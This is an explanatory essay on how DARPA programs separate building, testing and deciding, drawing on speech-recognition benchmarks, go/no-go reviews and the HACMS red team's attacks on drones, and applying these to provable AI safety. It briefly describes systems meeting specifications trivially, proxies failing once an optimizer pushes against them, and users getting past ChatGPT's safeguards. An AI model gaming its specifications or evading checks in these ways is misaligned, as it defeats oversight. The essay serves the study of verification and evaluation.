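# Independent evaluation teams and go/no-go milestones in DARPA verification programs, and their use in provable AI safety

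## How a DARPA program divides building, testing and deciding

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It has no laboratories of its own, so it pays companies, universities and research institutes, which it calls performers, to work for a few years on a problem that one official, the program manager, has chosen. Several DARPA programs have dealt with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware behaves as it should. In some of them, DARPA has paid one set of teams to build systems and another set to test them, and has made further funding depend on the results.

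When a team writes its own description of what a system must do, designs its own test and sets its own threshold for success, outsiders cannot tell whether the progress it reports comes from a better system or an easy test, even if the team reports honestly. Separating building, testing and deciding addresses this problem. A proof alone does not, because it shows only that the system meets the description, and the team can choose a description that is easy to meet. Provable AI programs, which aim to make AI safer through mathematical guarantees, have the same problem, usually with harder systems and vaguer descriptions.

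### From solicitation to final report

A program typically opens with a solicitation, a public document that sets out the goals and invites proposals. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) is a fairly ordinary one. The agency wanted AI that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, and enough evidence to trust it on an autonomous surveillance mission in a crowded city. It published the solicitation on June 1, asked for proposals by July 26, and planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months.

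ANSR has four technical areas (TAs). TA1 teams design the algorithms. TA2 teams work out how to show that the algorithms meet their specifications, and how to estimate the risk when they can't show this. TA3 teams supply the platform, the mission scenarios and the practice problems. The TA4 team tests what the others produce. DARPA expected to make several awards in TA1, at most two each in TA2 and TA3, and one in TA4.

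Under DARPA's staff guide (DARPA, 2023), the program manager and other government reviewers read the proposals, with at least three reviewers for each if any award may exceed $2 million. The manager then recommends which to fund. The director of the technical office normally makes the final choice, and may overrule the manager or withdraw the program's money altogether. A contracting officer then negotiates the awards. Contractors, including those who run tests, can only advise, because only government employees may award, administer or terminate contracts (DARPA, 2022).

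DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists eight organizations that would build algorithms for ANSR. Four of them (SRI International, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace) would also develop the assurance methods. The overlap has a decent engineering reason, since a method of proof has to fit the system it is about, and the solicitation allowed joint bids for exactly those two areas. But it means that some of the people building the system also build the argument that it is safe. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which holds the testing role, is responsible for challenging both the system and the argument.

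DARPA's standing terms, the *Proposer Instructions* (2024), reserve the agency's right to fund an award in increments, with options for continued work at the end of a phase. An option is an extension that the government may choose to buy. Under DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2025), an announcement for short exploratory projects, for example, phase 1 is the base contract and phase 2 is an option. Within each phase, the performer receives a fixed payment for every milestone it completes. These payment milestones are often confused with go/no-go milestones, which determine whether the team has a next phase at all.

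ANSR performers send DARPA monthly and quarterly reports, give a demonstration and submit a report at the end of each phase, and submit a final technical report when the program ends. Performers write all of these reports about their own work, so most of the record consists of self-reported results unless an evaluation team adds its own measurements. Outsiders may see even less, because performers can publish papers from unclassified fundamental research without prior review but need DARPA's written approval to release other research results. A reader can easily find a performer's paper and never find the test data that would support or refute it.

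### Who tests, and who pays the testers

DARPA asked the TA4 team in ANSR to do several jobs that builders might otherwise do themselves. The team develops the benchmarks, identifies the baselines and refines the program's metrics. It also acts as a red team and attacks the other teams' safety claims. For instance, it changes how people and vehicles move in a scene and measures how much performance drops. The target was a drop of less than 5 percent and a tenfold improvement over existing systems on mission measures.

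Targets like the second depend heavily on the baseline. The solicitation put existing object recognition at about 60 percent accuracy and activity recognition at 30 to 40 percent or less, and a builder who could pick a weaker comparison could show a large improvement much more easily. The metrics were unfinished when teams applied, because DARPA treated the measurement of trustworthiness as a research topic for TA4. That seems sensible for a new field, but someone has to check whether later refinements make the targets harder or easier to meet.

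DARPA can recruit an evaluation team through the solicitation, as it did here and in a program called FIRE, which made evaluation and testing a separate technical area, the fifth. Alternatively, the program manager can use government laboratories, federally funded research centers or university-affiliated research centers, as DARPA encourages for independent verification. DARPA pays these organizations through existing contracts or, for defense laboratories, by transferring funds directly. In both cases the testers' money comes from DARPA, and the performers don't control it.

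DARPA defines independent verification as work by an organization "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the one that developed the product. Its conflict-of-interest rules are looser for testing contractors than for support contractors, which help DARPA's staff manage programs. A support contractor may not also be a performer anywhere in the agency without a waiver from the deputy director. A testing contractor ordinarily gives up only the right to compete as a performer on the programs it tests, because DARPA reasons that it sees one system and not the agency's plans. A laboratory can therefore test a company's work in one program and work with that company in another.

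The definition also requires the evaluation team to be independent of the developer, but not of the program manager. Officials have their own conflict-of-interest rules. In DARPA's example, someone on loan from Stanford may not review Stanford's proposals or help run its contract. But a manager can want the program to look good without having a financial conflict, and the manager is the evaluation team's customer.

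### Three ways for funding to stop

The quietest way to end a team's work is to decline an option. The government has a set period in which to take up the next phase, and if the contracting officer does nothing, the work ends with the current one. This can happen even to a team that hits every target, because the federal rule, as Cherry Bekaert's *Common Contracting Options and Considerations* quotes it, lets an officer exercise an option only after determining, among other things, that funds are available.

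In a down-selection, DARPA chooses among competing teams. In RACER, a program on fast off-road driving by robotic vehicles, DARPA ran three experiments and, according to Shephard's *DARPA RACER robotic vehicle programme approaches its second phase*, reviewed the latest trial before choosing a team or teams to continue. ExecutiveGov (2024) lists two groups in phase 2, one with the University of Washington and Overland AI and the other including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Being selected shows that a team seemed more promising than the teams that were dropped. All the teams could still have been weak, or all could have been good and the budget too small to keep them.

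Cancelling part of a program removes a technical area, a phase or a goal for every team at once. The decision reflects a judgment about the research question or about money, and is weak evidence about any one performer.

Down-selection, cancellation and go/no-go milestones get mixed up because the paperwork can look identical. An agency can down-select by exercising some teams' options and letting the others lapse, and can cancel a phase by letting all of them lapse. In *Disruptioneering*, DARPA reserves the right to continue all, some, one or none of the agreements after phase 1, depending on funds and technical performance. None of this requires a go/no-go milestone, which is a result fixed in advance on which continued funding depends. ANSR has numerical targets, but DARPA wrote only that they "may serve as the basis" for judging whether progress warrants further funding. That wording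 lets the government fund a team that misses the targets or drop one that meets them. To interpret a report that a team "did not continue", a reader needs to know which decision ended its work, what the target was and who measured the result.

### What a proof establishes

An invented example shows why a perfect proof still leaves work for a tester. A hospital pump delivers a painkiller on request. Its controller keeps a running total *T* of the milligrams given, which it resets to zero each midnight. When a request arrives for *r* milligrams, a positive whole number, the controller gives the dose if *T* + *r* ≤ 30 and refuses otherwise. The formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do, is that *T* never exceeds 30.

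The proof starts at midnight, when *T* is 0, which is within the limit. Suppose *T* is within the limit when a request arrives. If the controller gives the dose, it has checked that *T* + *r* ≤ 30, and *T* + *r* is the new total. If it refuses, *T* doesn't change. So no sequence of requests, however long or maliciously chosen, can push *T* past 30. Testing could never establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences to try.

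In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a checker verifies every step. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the checker can be a few hundred lines long, and that people need to understand only the checker, even if they can't follow the proof or the system.

The pump can still kill someone while meeting its specification, which limits the dose per calendar day but not over any other period. A patient who requests 30 milligrams at 23:59 and another 30 at 00:01 receives 60 in two minutes.

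The arithmetic is another weak point. The proof is about a model of the program that treats *T* and *r* as ordinary whole numbers and leaves out the pump's chip. Suppose the chip stores sums in eight bits, so that it counts up to 255 and then starts again from zero. If *T* is 20 and the request is for 240, the sum should be 260, but the chip stores 4. Since 4 is below 30, the pump delivers 240 milligrams and records the day's total as 4.

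A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Here the attacker can send any request at any time but cannot change the clock, because anyone who could move it past midnight would get a fresh allowance whenever they liked. HACMS, DARPA's program on vehicles that resist hacking, instead gave its red team full access. The clock is also part of the trusted computing base, the hardware, software and tools that the proof relies on being correct, along with the chip, the compiler that translated the program, and the proof checker. Such assumptions can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formally verified systems that attackers hacked by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

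Another possible failure is a pump that satisfies the specification by refusing every request. A team that had promised a verified pump could build this one, prove it correct in an afternoon and report success. An outside tester would catch the problem at the first request. The tester would need to try absurd inputs to find the eight-bit fault, and to ask what the limit is for to find the midnight gap.

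### The same scheme for AI

Provable AI programs take their common vocabulary from Dalrymple and colleagues, whose approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings; for the pump, it would cover the patient's body, the strength of the drug and the clock. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation.

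The world model is the large addition. Without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but most of what people fear from AI happens after the output. The world model can also include a threat model, and in an example about translating computer code, Dalrymple and colleagues list the attacker's powers as part of it. The specification also becomes harder to write, because "no harm" is less easily defined than "no more than 30 milligrams." A measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgments well in ordinary cases but stop matching them once a capable system optimizes against it.

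Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing can substitute for guarantees. They note that red teams can miss serious failures, and that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release even though it had been evaluated for months. On their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, ad hoc testing is level 1 and strong guarantees begin at level 8.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Proponents of provable AI safety reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The point about assumptions seems right, but any particular team's assumptions could still be bad.

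They calculate that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand and about 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million. The proof is the same in both cases and does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. If the team that built the model makes that estimate, the guarantee depends on a self-reported result.

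## Where the practices came from: NIST speech tests and the go/no-go rule

DARPA's speech recognition researchers also once had a problem with self-reported results. In 1971 the agency began a five-year program to build computers that could understand sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with fewer than 10 percent errors, but it let each team choose its own subject matter. Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon University system that answered questions about a collection of documents, met the goal with about 5 percent errors. Its grammar allowed an average of about 33 possible next words at each point in a sentence. A rival system from the company BBN dealt with travel budgets, had to choose among nearly 200 words at each point, and understood fewer than half of its sentences. Nobody could tell how much of Harpy's lead came from better engineering and how much from an easier task.

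Speech recognition already had a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, had published a letter accusing the field of relying on glamour and deceit. DARPA did not renew the program when it ended in 1976 and largely stayed out of the field for ten years.

### One test for every team

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1986, it asked another government agency, the National Bureau of Standards, to measure the results. The agency, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, had no recognizer in the competition and nothing to gain from any team's score. The first test took place in March 1987. Speakers read questions that a naval officer might ask about ships, again with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

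The details changed over the years, but the procedure was roughly as follows. DARPA and NIST wrote an evaluation plan that fixed the task, the scoring rule and the answer format. Every laboratory received the same transcribed recordings for training and practice, along with a copy of the scoring program. NIST held back another set of recordings. On the test date it released the sound without the transcripts, and each laboratory ran its system and returned the words it recognized. NIST scored all the answers with the same program, let the laboratories challenge mistakes in the official transcripts, and published the results. The teams then met at a workshop to explain what they had done.

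The laboratories still ran the systems on their own machines, so a dishonest team could have listened to the recordings and corrected its output by hand. The rules forbade this, and a team that cheated would also have had to explain a surprising score to its rivals in person and repeat it on new recordings in the next round.

The usual measure was the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions, *S*), the missing words (deletions, *D*) and the extra words (insertions, *I*). It then divides the total by the number of words in the transcript, *N*:

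word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose a speaker says "show all ships in the gulf by noon" and the system returns "show small ships in gulf by the noon." The system replaced "all" with "small," dropped "the" before "gulf," and added "the" before "noon." Three errors in eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the system adds enough words.

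The measure treats all words alike. Dropping "the" counts as much as dropping "not," although only the second mistake is likely to reverse the meaning of a sentence. In a later series of tests, on spoken questions about airline flights, NIST therefore also scored the answers that systems retrieved from a database. For a time it counted a wrong answer as two errors and a refusal to answer as one. If a system's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering adds 2(1 − *p*) errors on average, so it gives a better expected score than refusing only when *p* is above one half. A system that refused every question would score 100 percent error. This kind of rule would penalize the painkiller pump that meets its specification by never giving a dose.

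### What happened to the error rates

By the mid-1990s the best systems got fewer than 4 percent of the words wrong on the naval questions. But on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers, machines got about 43 percent of the words wrong and human listeners about 4 percent. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* later put the error rate for telephone conversation in recent NIST tests at 25 to 30 percent, with much worse results for meetings recorded by microphones a few feet from the speakers.

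In 2017 Microsoft and IBM both reported error rates of a little over 5 percent on Switchboard calls that NIST had used in a test in 2000. The test recordings changed between the 1990s and 2000, so the comparison with 43 percent is rough. The companies also scored themselves on a test whose answers had been available for years. A researcher can unintentionally tune a system to an old test by keeping the changes that improve the score. NIST had to keep collecting new recordings because a test is no longer withheld after it has been used. DARPA later applied the same idea to software analysis in a program called STAC, which used hidden test programs.

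### Why the funders came back

Mark Liberman, a University of Pennsylvania linguist who founded the consortium that distributes many of these recordings, calls this way of working the common task method. In his account, it began as protection against fraud. A skeptic like Pierce did not need to trust the researchers, because an outside agency set and marked the test. DARPA could therefore justify starting the program, and later continuing it, since its managers could show their superiors how far the error rate had fallen.

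Liberman thinks the less obvious benefits mattered at least as much. Because the scoring program was automatic and public, a laboratory could find out the same day whether a change helped. Everyone worked on the same data, so a team could see that a rival's idea was better and copy it. Newcomers didn't have to collect their own recordings, and some groups took part without DARPA money.

Liberman took part in this work, and faster computers and larger collections of speech would probably have lowered error rates under almost any management. His claim about trust is easier to accept, because a measured fall in errors is useful to a funder whatever caused it, as long as the researchers didn't achieve it by choosing an easier test.

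Some researchers disliked the method because annual tests gave teams good reason to adjust their existing systems rather than try a new approach, which would usually score worse until somebody had spent years on it. The whole field could end up making small improvements to the same design. Liberman replies that small improvements add up, and that shared tests help people discover which ones are real. A funder can also set a harder task when scores stop improving, as DARPA did when it went from read sentences to news broadcasts and telephone calls.

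The history of neural networks partly supports both sides. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, most speech laboratories refined an older statistical method and gave neural networks little attention. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used Switchboard to show that deep neural networks cut errors by about a third, and the field switched to them within a few years. The shared test probably did little to encourage work on neural networks while their results were weak, but made their later advantage very hard to dispute.

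### Heilmeier's exams

The NIST tests gave DARPA scores it could trust, but they did not settle what score a team needed to keep its funding. That part of the approach owes more to George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977 and asked the same questions about every proposed program. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight. The first seven cover the program's goal, stated without jargon; current practice and its limits; what is new in the approach and why it should succeed; who cares; the risks; the cost; and how long the work will take. The eighth is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

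The wording may not be Heilmeier's own. Caltech's *Heilmeier Catechism* describes its questions as ones that Heilmeier "was purported to have asked." It lists seven, with cost and time combined into one, but both versions include the question about exams.

Two of the questions matter most here. The proposer has to state a baseline when asked how something is done today, and has to say in advance what would count as success when asked about exams. But the proposer answers both, and neither covers who will write the exam, who will mark it, or what happens to a team that fails.

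### The 2005 dispute

Anthony Tether, who directed DARPA from 2001 to 2009, attached consequences to the tests by holding go/no-go reviews of programs, often every 12 to 18 months. Many academic computer scientists objected. The Computing Research Association (CRA), one of the critics, says that a presidential advisory committee, several federal studies and press coverage together persuaded Congress to look into DARPA's support for computer science.

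The House Committee on Science held the hearing on May 12, 2005. The official record, *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), includes the testimony, the written answers that followed, and the articles that had started the argument. Both sides agreed that between fiscal years 2001 and 2004, DARPA's spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million, while the part that went directly to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million.

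Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, two computer scientists who sat on the advisory committee, had argued in *Science* that go/no-go reviews, secrecy and limits on foreign students discouraged university researchers from taking part. Six computing organizations made a similar case in a joint statement. William Wulf, the president of the National Academy of Engineering, explained most fully how the reviews might do harm. He had received DARPA money in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the agency monitored the work but accepted that results might take five or ten years. Wulf argued that a contract requiring demonstrable results every 12 months builds in a short-term focus, however much money comes with it.

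Wulf estimated that an idea takes about 15 years to get from the laboratory to a product. A review at 18 months would come a tenth of the way through that period. He also pointed out that the harm from stopping too early is very hard to see, because it consists of things that nobody invented.

Tether replied that the programs were long-range and that the reviews only put their steps in order. DARPA's managers asked what had to be true first for a project to work, and what had to be true after that. If the first was false, paying for the second made no sense. "We call them go/no-gos, which I think frightens some people," Tether told the committee. He compared a project without them to a university that takes a student's money for four years and awards a degree without an exam.

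This is a good argument for projects whose steps are known in advance. If a new battery depends on a new material, it makes sense to test the material before designing the battery. The argument is weaker for research whose most useful result is a surprise. At the hearing, Tether described email as a by-product of a project to connect computers, and offered this as evidence that work with a practical goal can produce discoveries. That seems true, but a go/no-go test for the network would not have measured email, and a team that failed the test might have lost its funding before anyone noticed what else it had made.

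Tether also said that the reviews did not apply to basic research, which DARPA paid for with grants of two or three years and few conditions. But by DARPA's account, universities received nearly four times as much from its budgets for applied research and technology development as from its basic research budget. Only a little over a fifth of their DARPA money was therefore exempt.

### How much harm the reviews did

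The fall in university funding is weaker evidence against the reviews than the critics suggested. DARPA gave the House Committee on Science a breakdown by subject. Universities' share of the supercomputing program fell from $67 million to $14 million as the work moved from research to building machines. Their cybersecurity funding fell from $20 million to $4 million as DARPA classified more of the work. Their funding for intelligent software fell from about $28 million to about $8 million as those projects matured. Congress also cancelled a counterterrorism program that had paid universities at least $11 million a year. These losses come to about $100 million, more than the net decline of $91 million.

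All of this could be explained without go/no-go reviews, but the reviews may still have contributed. The critics complained that DARPA had moved from research toward finished products, and frequent reviews favor projects that are nearly finished. The figures also exclude researchers who never applied.

Tether complained that the critics never named the research DARPA was failing to fund. Wulf named several subjects in a written reply, including computer security that does not depend on guarding a perimeter, more reliable software, and new models of parallel computing. His suggestions were reasonable, but they were fields of research rather than projects that a review had ended. When the committee asked about cognitive computing, Tether's main example of long-range work, Wulf did not know the program well enough to judge it. The other outside witness, Tom Leighton of the internet company Akamai,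 thought the area worthwhile but did not know the program directly. A hearing was unlikely to settle the question. Researchers who later studied project termination at the energy agency ARPA-E at least had project records to work with.

DARPA planned to cut its supercomputing program to one team in 2006. Tether wrote that two would be better, because DARPA could compare their approaches and keep up the competitive pressure. Keeping the second team would cost about $70 million in fiscal year 2007. DARPA eventually kept two teams, Cray and IBM.

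Neither side said much about who should do the measuring. Tether told the committee that DARPA negotiated the measures of progress with the people doing the work, so researchers helped choose how they would be judged. Speech research had shown how to avoid this by having NIST run the tests, and DARPA combined independent testing with go/no-go targets in GALE, a translation program that began in 2005. NIST organized tests in which human editors corrected the machine translations, and it counted how many changes they needed. DARPA set target scores that each team had to reach before it could continue.

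### After Tether

Regina Dugan, who succeeded Tether in 2009, set out to repair DARPA's relations with universities. The short cycle survived in at least some programs. ANSR's phases are about as long as the intervals that Lazowska and Patterson had complained about. But ANSR's targets are not a strict go/no-go rule, and its evaluation team refines the measures, so the builders no longer negotiate them alone with the program manager.

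## HACMS: vehicles attacked by a red team with full access

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, tested its researchers' work without the penalty for failure that Anthony Tether had defended. DARPA paid professional hackers to attack the vehicles that the researchers built, and gave the hackers the source code and design documents. It told bidders at the outset that it didn't expect to drop any team.

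*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers had found four ways by 2011 to replace all the software in an ordinary car without touching it. One was a song on a CD that took over the car's stereo, which shared a network with the brakes. Two recent achievements suggested that proof could help: seL4, a small operating-system kernel that its Australian developers had proved correct, and CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. The article is probably the best-known account of HACMS, but all three of its writers managed the program. The red team's own report differs from it in places.

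### The plan of 2012

Kathleen Fisher, who launched HACMS, presented the plan to possible bidders in February 2012. She later became head of ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI. The slides from the meeting, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), set out three phases of 18 months each and five technical areas (TAs). TA1 teams would supply military vehicles and teach the other researchers about them. TA2 and TA3 teams would find ways to produce verified operating systems and control software, and TA4 teams would fit the pieces together. TA5 was the red team, which the slides call the "voice of the offense."

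DARPA planned to group the builders into one or more design teams. It wrote that these teams "will not be competitively evaluated" and that it did not expect to eliminate any of them. It ended up with two, an Air Team and a Ground Team. The Air Team's project cost $18 million, according to *SMACCM*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota all worked on both teams. A contest between teams with so many members in common would have made little sense, and by cooperating, both teams could build on seL4.

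Each team had an open vehicle, which every researcher could study, and a restricted one, which only people with ties to it could work on. The Air Team's were a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. The Ground Team's were a small robot and a self-driving version of a military truck that hauls heavy equipment. Because of the restrictions, researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the Air Team's account, reports that the engineers needed only some support from the researchers. This is useful evidence that other people can use the tools, since new tools often work well only for their inventors.

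DARPA also defined a successful attack in advance. The red team would succeed if it injected its own code, made the sensors deliver false values, or prevented the users from achieving their mission. It was to concentrate on the parts that HACMS researchers had built. If the outer defenses failed, it could communicate directly with the control systems.

Under the schedule, the red team had until month 3 to assess the open vehicles as they came from the manufacturer, and until month 6 to assess the military ones. In month 17 of every phase, the builders would hand over their improved vehicles, and the red team would deliver its assessment by the end of month 18.

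The HACMS red-team evaluation had most of the elements of a go/no-go milestone. DARPA had decided what would count as a failure and who would look for it, but the plan didn't set a score that teams had to reach to keep their funding. If an attack worked, the builders got a list of repairs for the next phase.

### The break-ins of 2013

The red team consisted of the nonprofit engineering company Draper Laboratory, the security firm Assured Information Security (AIS), and Oxford University. AIS did most of the hacking, while Draper and Oxford developed tools that search software for flaws.

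For the baseline assessment, the red team had six weeks of unrestricted access to the vehicles, their documents and their source code. It found serious flaws in every vehicle. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter itself. The team hacked the helicopter in less than an hour because software from outside suppliers had memory errors and was poorly configured. According to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter.

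These break-ins showed that the red team was competent and that the vehicles were vulnerable. DARPA still makes such comparisons in its current PROVERS program, where red teams test systems before and after the builders improve them. However, the original vehicles were a weak baseline for judging formal methods, because any competent security engineer with a share of $18 million would have made the quadcopter much harder to hijack. Its radio link had no encryption, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control it than about keeping strangers out.

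A control team could have measured this effect by securing the same quadcopter with ordinary tools and submitting it to the same red team, but none of the five technical areas included such a team. HACMS could therefore show that its vehicles became more secure, but not how much of the improvement came from proof and how much from careful engineering by people thinking about security for the first time.

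### Six weeks with the source code

In Phase 1 the Air Team replaced most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what it called high-assurance code. Galois wrote much of it in Ivory, a new programming language that rules out common mistakes. For instance, Ivory programmers can't do arithmetic on memory addresses, and every array has a fixed length.

The team proved three main properties of the quadcopter. First, its software was memory safe, which means that it never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. In many attacks on software without this property, the attacker sends a message longer than the space reserved for it, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory, where the computer may later run it as a program. Second, the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication. Third, every valid message that reached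 the quadcopter would eventually affect the motors, which rules out a quadcopter that is secure only because it ignores every command.

The red team again had six weeks, the source code and all the design documents, but found no way to disrupt the quadcopter by radio. A DARPA security expert called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet." The red team also checked whether the vehicles still did their jobs. At this stage, the quadcopter retained about 80 percent of its satellite-guided route-following.

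Giving attackers this much information makes a failed attack stronger evidence of security. If the red team had seen only the finished quadcopter, it might have spent most of the six weeks working out the radio protocol, and its failure might have shown only that six weeks was too short. Real attackers may have years to study a design, so HACMS assumed that they already knew everything about it.

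Fisher and colleagues limited the HACMS threat model to remote attacks, because a remote attacker can hit many vehicles at once, while physical attacks on the same scale need far more people and equipment. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The Air Team made two further assumptions. The first was that an enemy could jam the radio frequency, which nobody can prevent, so the team promised only that valid commands would work if they arrived and that the vehicle would respond sensibly if it lost contact. The second was that an authorized user could give any order, including one to crash, since a military operator might have good reason to destroy the aircraft. An attacker who stole that user's credentials would have the same power.

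Jamming was out of scope, although it can prevent users from achieving their mission, which was one of DARPA's criteria for a successful attack in 2012. Excluding it was reasonable, since no software proof can keep a radio channel clear. But "the red team failed" means only that it failed using the methods that were in scope.

### Starting from the inside

For a harder test in Phase 2, the Air Team gave the quadcopter a second computer, which communicated with the ground and planned the route. They also added a camera program running on Linux, an ordinary, unverified operating system. Most real vehicles contain old or commercial software that would be too expensive to replace, and the team wanted to show that a flaw in such software need not endanger everything else.

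The separation relied on the seL4 kernel, which controls the memory, devices and messages available to each program. Each program holds a set of permissions, and the kernel blocks anything they don't cover. Linux and the camera software ran in one partition, while the code that handled commands from the ground ran in another. An attacker with root access, the highest level of privilege, can do anything within Linux, but Linux had no permission to read or change the other partition.

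Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration video that DARPA later showed to hackers. In it, a red team attacks a quadcopter running conventional software. The team enters through a flaw in the camera program, overwrites the encryption keys that protect the command link, and flies the quadcopter back to the team's own base. With seL4, an attacker can still destroy the camera software but can't reach the keys.

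HACMS gave its red team root access to the Linux partition and another six weeks. The team could run any code there but could not break out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the vehicle. It also failed to break in remotely. In one test, it launched an attack from software inside the quadcopter during a flight. The attack disabled the camera program, but the flight controls kept working.

This was probably the most informative test in the program. When a remote attack fails, the defenses behind the first one remain untested, but DARPA tested them directly by letting the red team in. The test also checked a property that seL4's developers had proved mathematically, that the kernel could keep partitions separate. The proof for the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of code runs to about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. If the red team had escaped, it would have exposed an error in the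 proof's assumptions or in the Air Team's configuration of the kernel.

Much of the surrounding software had no such proof. The helicopter's flight-control computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because of its hardware. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the computer running seL4 stood between VxWorks and the outside world. They also had not verified most of the tool that assembled the final software. All of this belonged to the trusted computing base.

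### The helicopter flights

Little Bird flew with seL4 on board in July 2015, about 18 months ahead of the original plan. The safety pilot noticed no difference in handling, which answered a practical objection to formal methods, that verified software would be too slow for a real aircraft.

Some later flights included attacks. In one, an infected device plugged into the helicopter's USB port tried to spread a virus from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In another, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed against the final software. They also went beyond the original threat model, since somebody has to be at the helicopter to plug in a USB device.

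DARPA's case study gives a more dramatic account, in which the red team attacked from the camera partition while two test pilots flew the helicopter. DARPA writes that the HACMS team was confident enough to risk the pilots' lives, but the danger was probably smaller than this suggests, because the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and take over.

The flights are good evidence that the software worked in a real aircraft, but weaker evidence about security than the six-week assessments. A staged attack has a known entry point and goal, so the builders can prepare for it. In an open-ended assessment, the attackers can look for something the builders haven't considered.

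### What the red team found at the end

In August 2017, a few months after the final demonstration, Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the Air Team, told a reporter that the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit (McKenna, 2017, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*). The Air Team's technical report, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017), was more careful, claiming provable security against "many classes of cyber-attack."

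The red team published its own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), a month after the interview. The team reported that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack better than many systems already in use. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. It also reported remaining vulnerabilities, which it sorted into specification weaknesses, communication weaknesses and misuse of the tools.

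The specification weaknesses are the most relevant to provable AI. The red team got one of the air vehicles to violate its geofence, the software meant to keep it inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues describe the geofencing on both aircraft as high-assurance, and the builders had proved the helicopter's geofencing functionally correct, meaning it did what its specification required. Draper Laboratory does not identify the aircraft or explain the attack, but attributes the problem to a specification that didn't match what people would expect of a geofence. For example, a specification might require an aircraft to turn back when it reaches the boundary, and a fast aircraft would then overshoot.

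The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the builders had a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. A vehicle that travels at speed *v* and brakes with constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model assumes a deceleration of 4 meters per second squared. At 10 meters per second, the predicted stopping distance is 12.5 meters. If the real vehicle manages only half that deceleration, it needs 25 meters. Software that starts braking 15 meters from a wall would then hit it, even though the model predicts that the vehicle will stop in time. Dalrymple and colleagues' ε is meant to cover this sort of world-model error.

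The red team found critical vulnerabilities in the final vehicles' communications that corresponded to nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles' communications. The program had ruled many aspects of communications security out of scope early on, and nobody had claimed to prove the encryption secure.

The Phase 1 proof about discarding unauthenticated messages therefore gave less protection than it might seem to. While preparing to model an early version of the quadcopter's communication software, the red team's analysts found that it allowed a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. The replayed message is well formed and carries valid authentication, so a vehicle that checks only those two things will obey it. The builders could fix this flaw once they knew about it, but a proof of the original property would not have revealed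 it.

The last group of problems came from people who used the tools without fully understanding them. They overestimated the tools' guarantees and ended up with insecure systems. This is a fairly serious limitation, since the Ground Team aimed to let non-experts build secure vehicles.

Little of this appears in the better-known accounts. In the one-page summary *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher writes that the red team could not disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in any test after the first. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's praise at length and write that the team found nothing exploitable in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, but they leave out the remaining vulnerabilities. DARPA claims in its case study that nobody has ever hacked the system.

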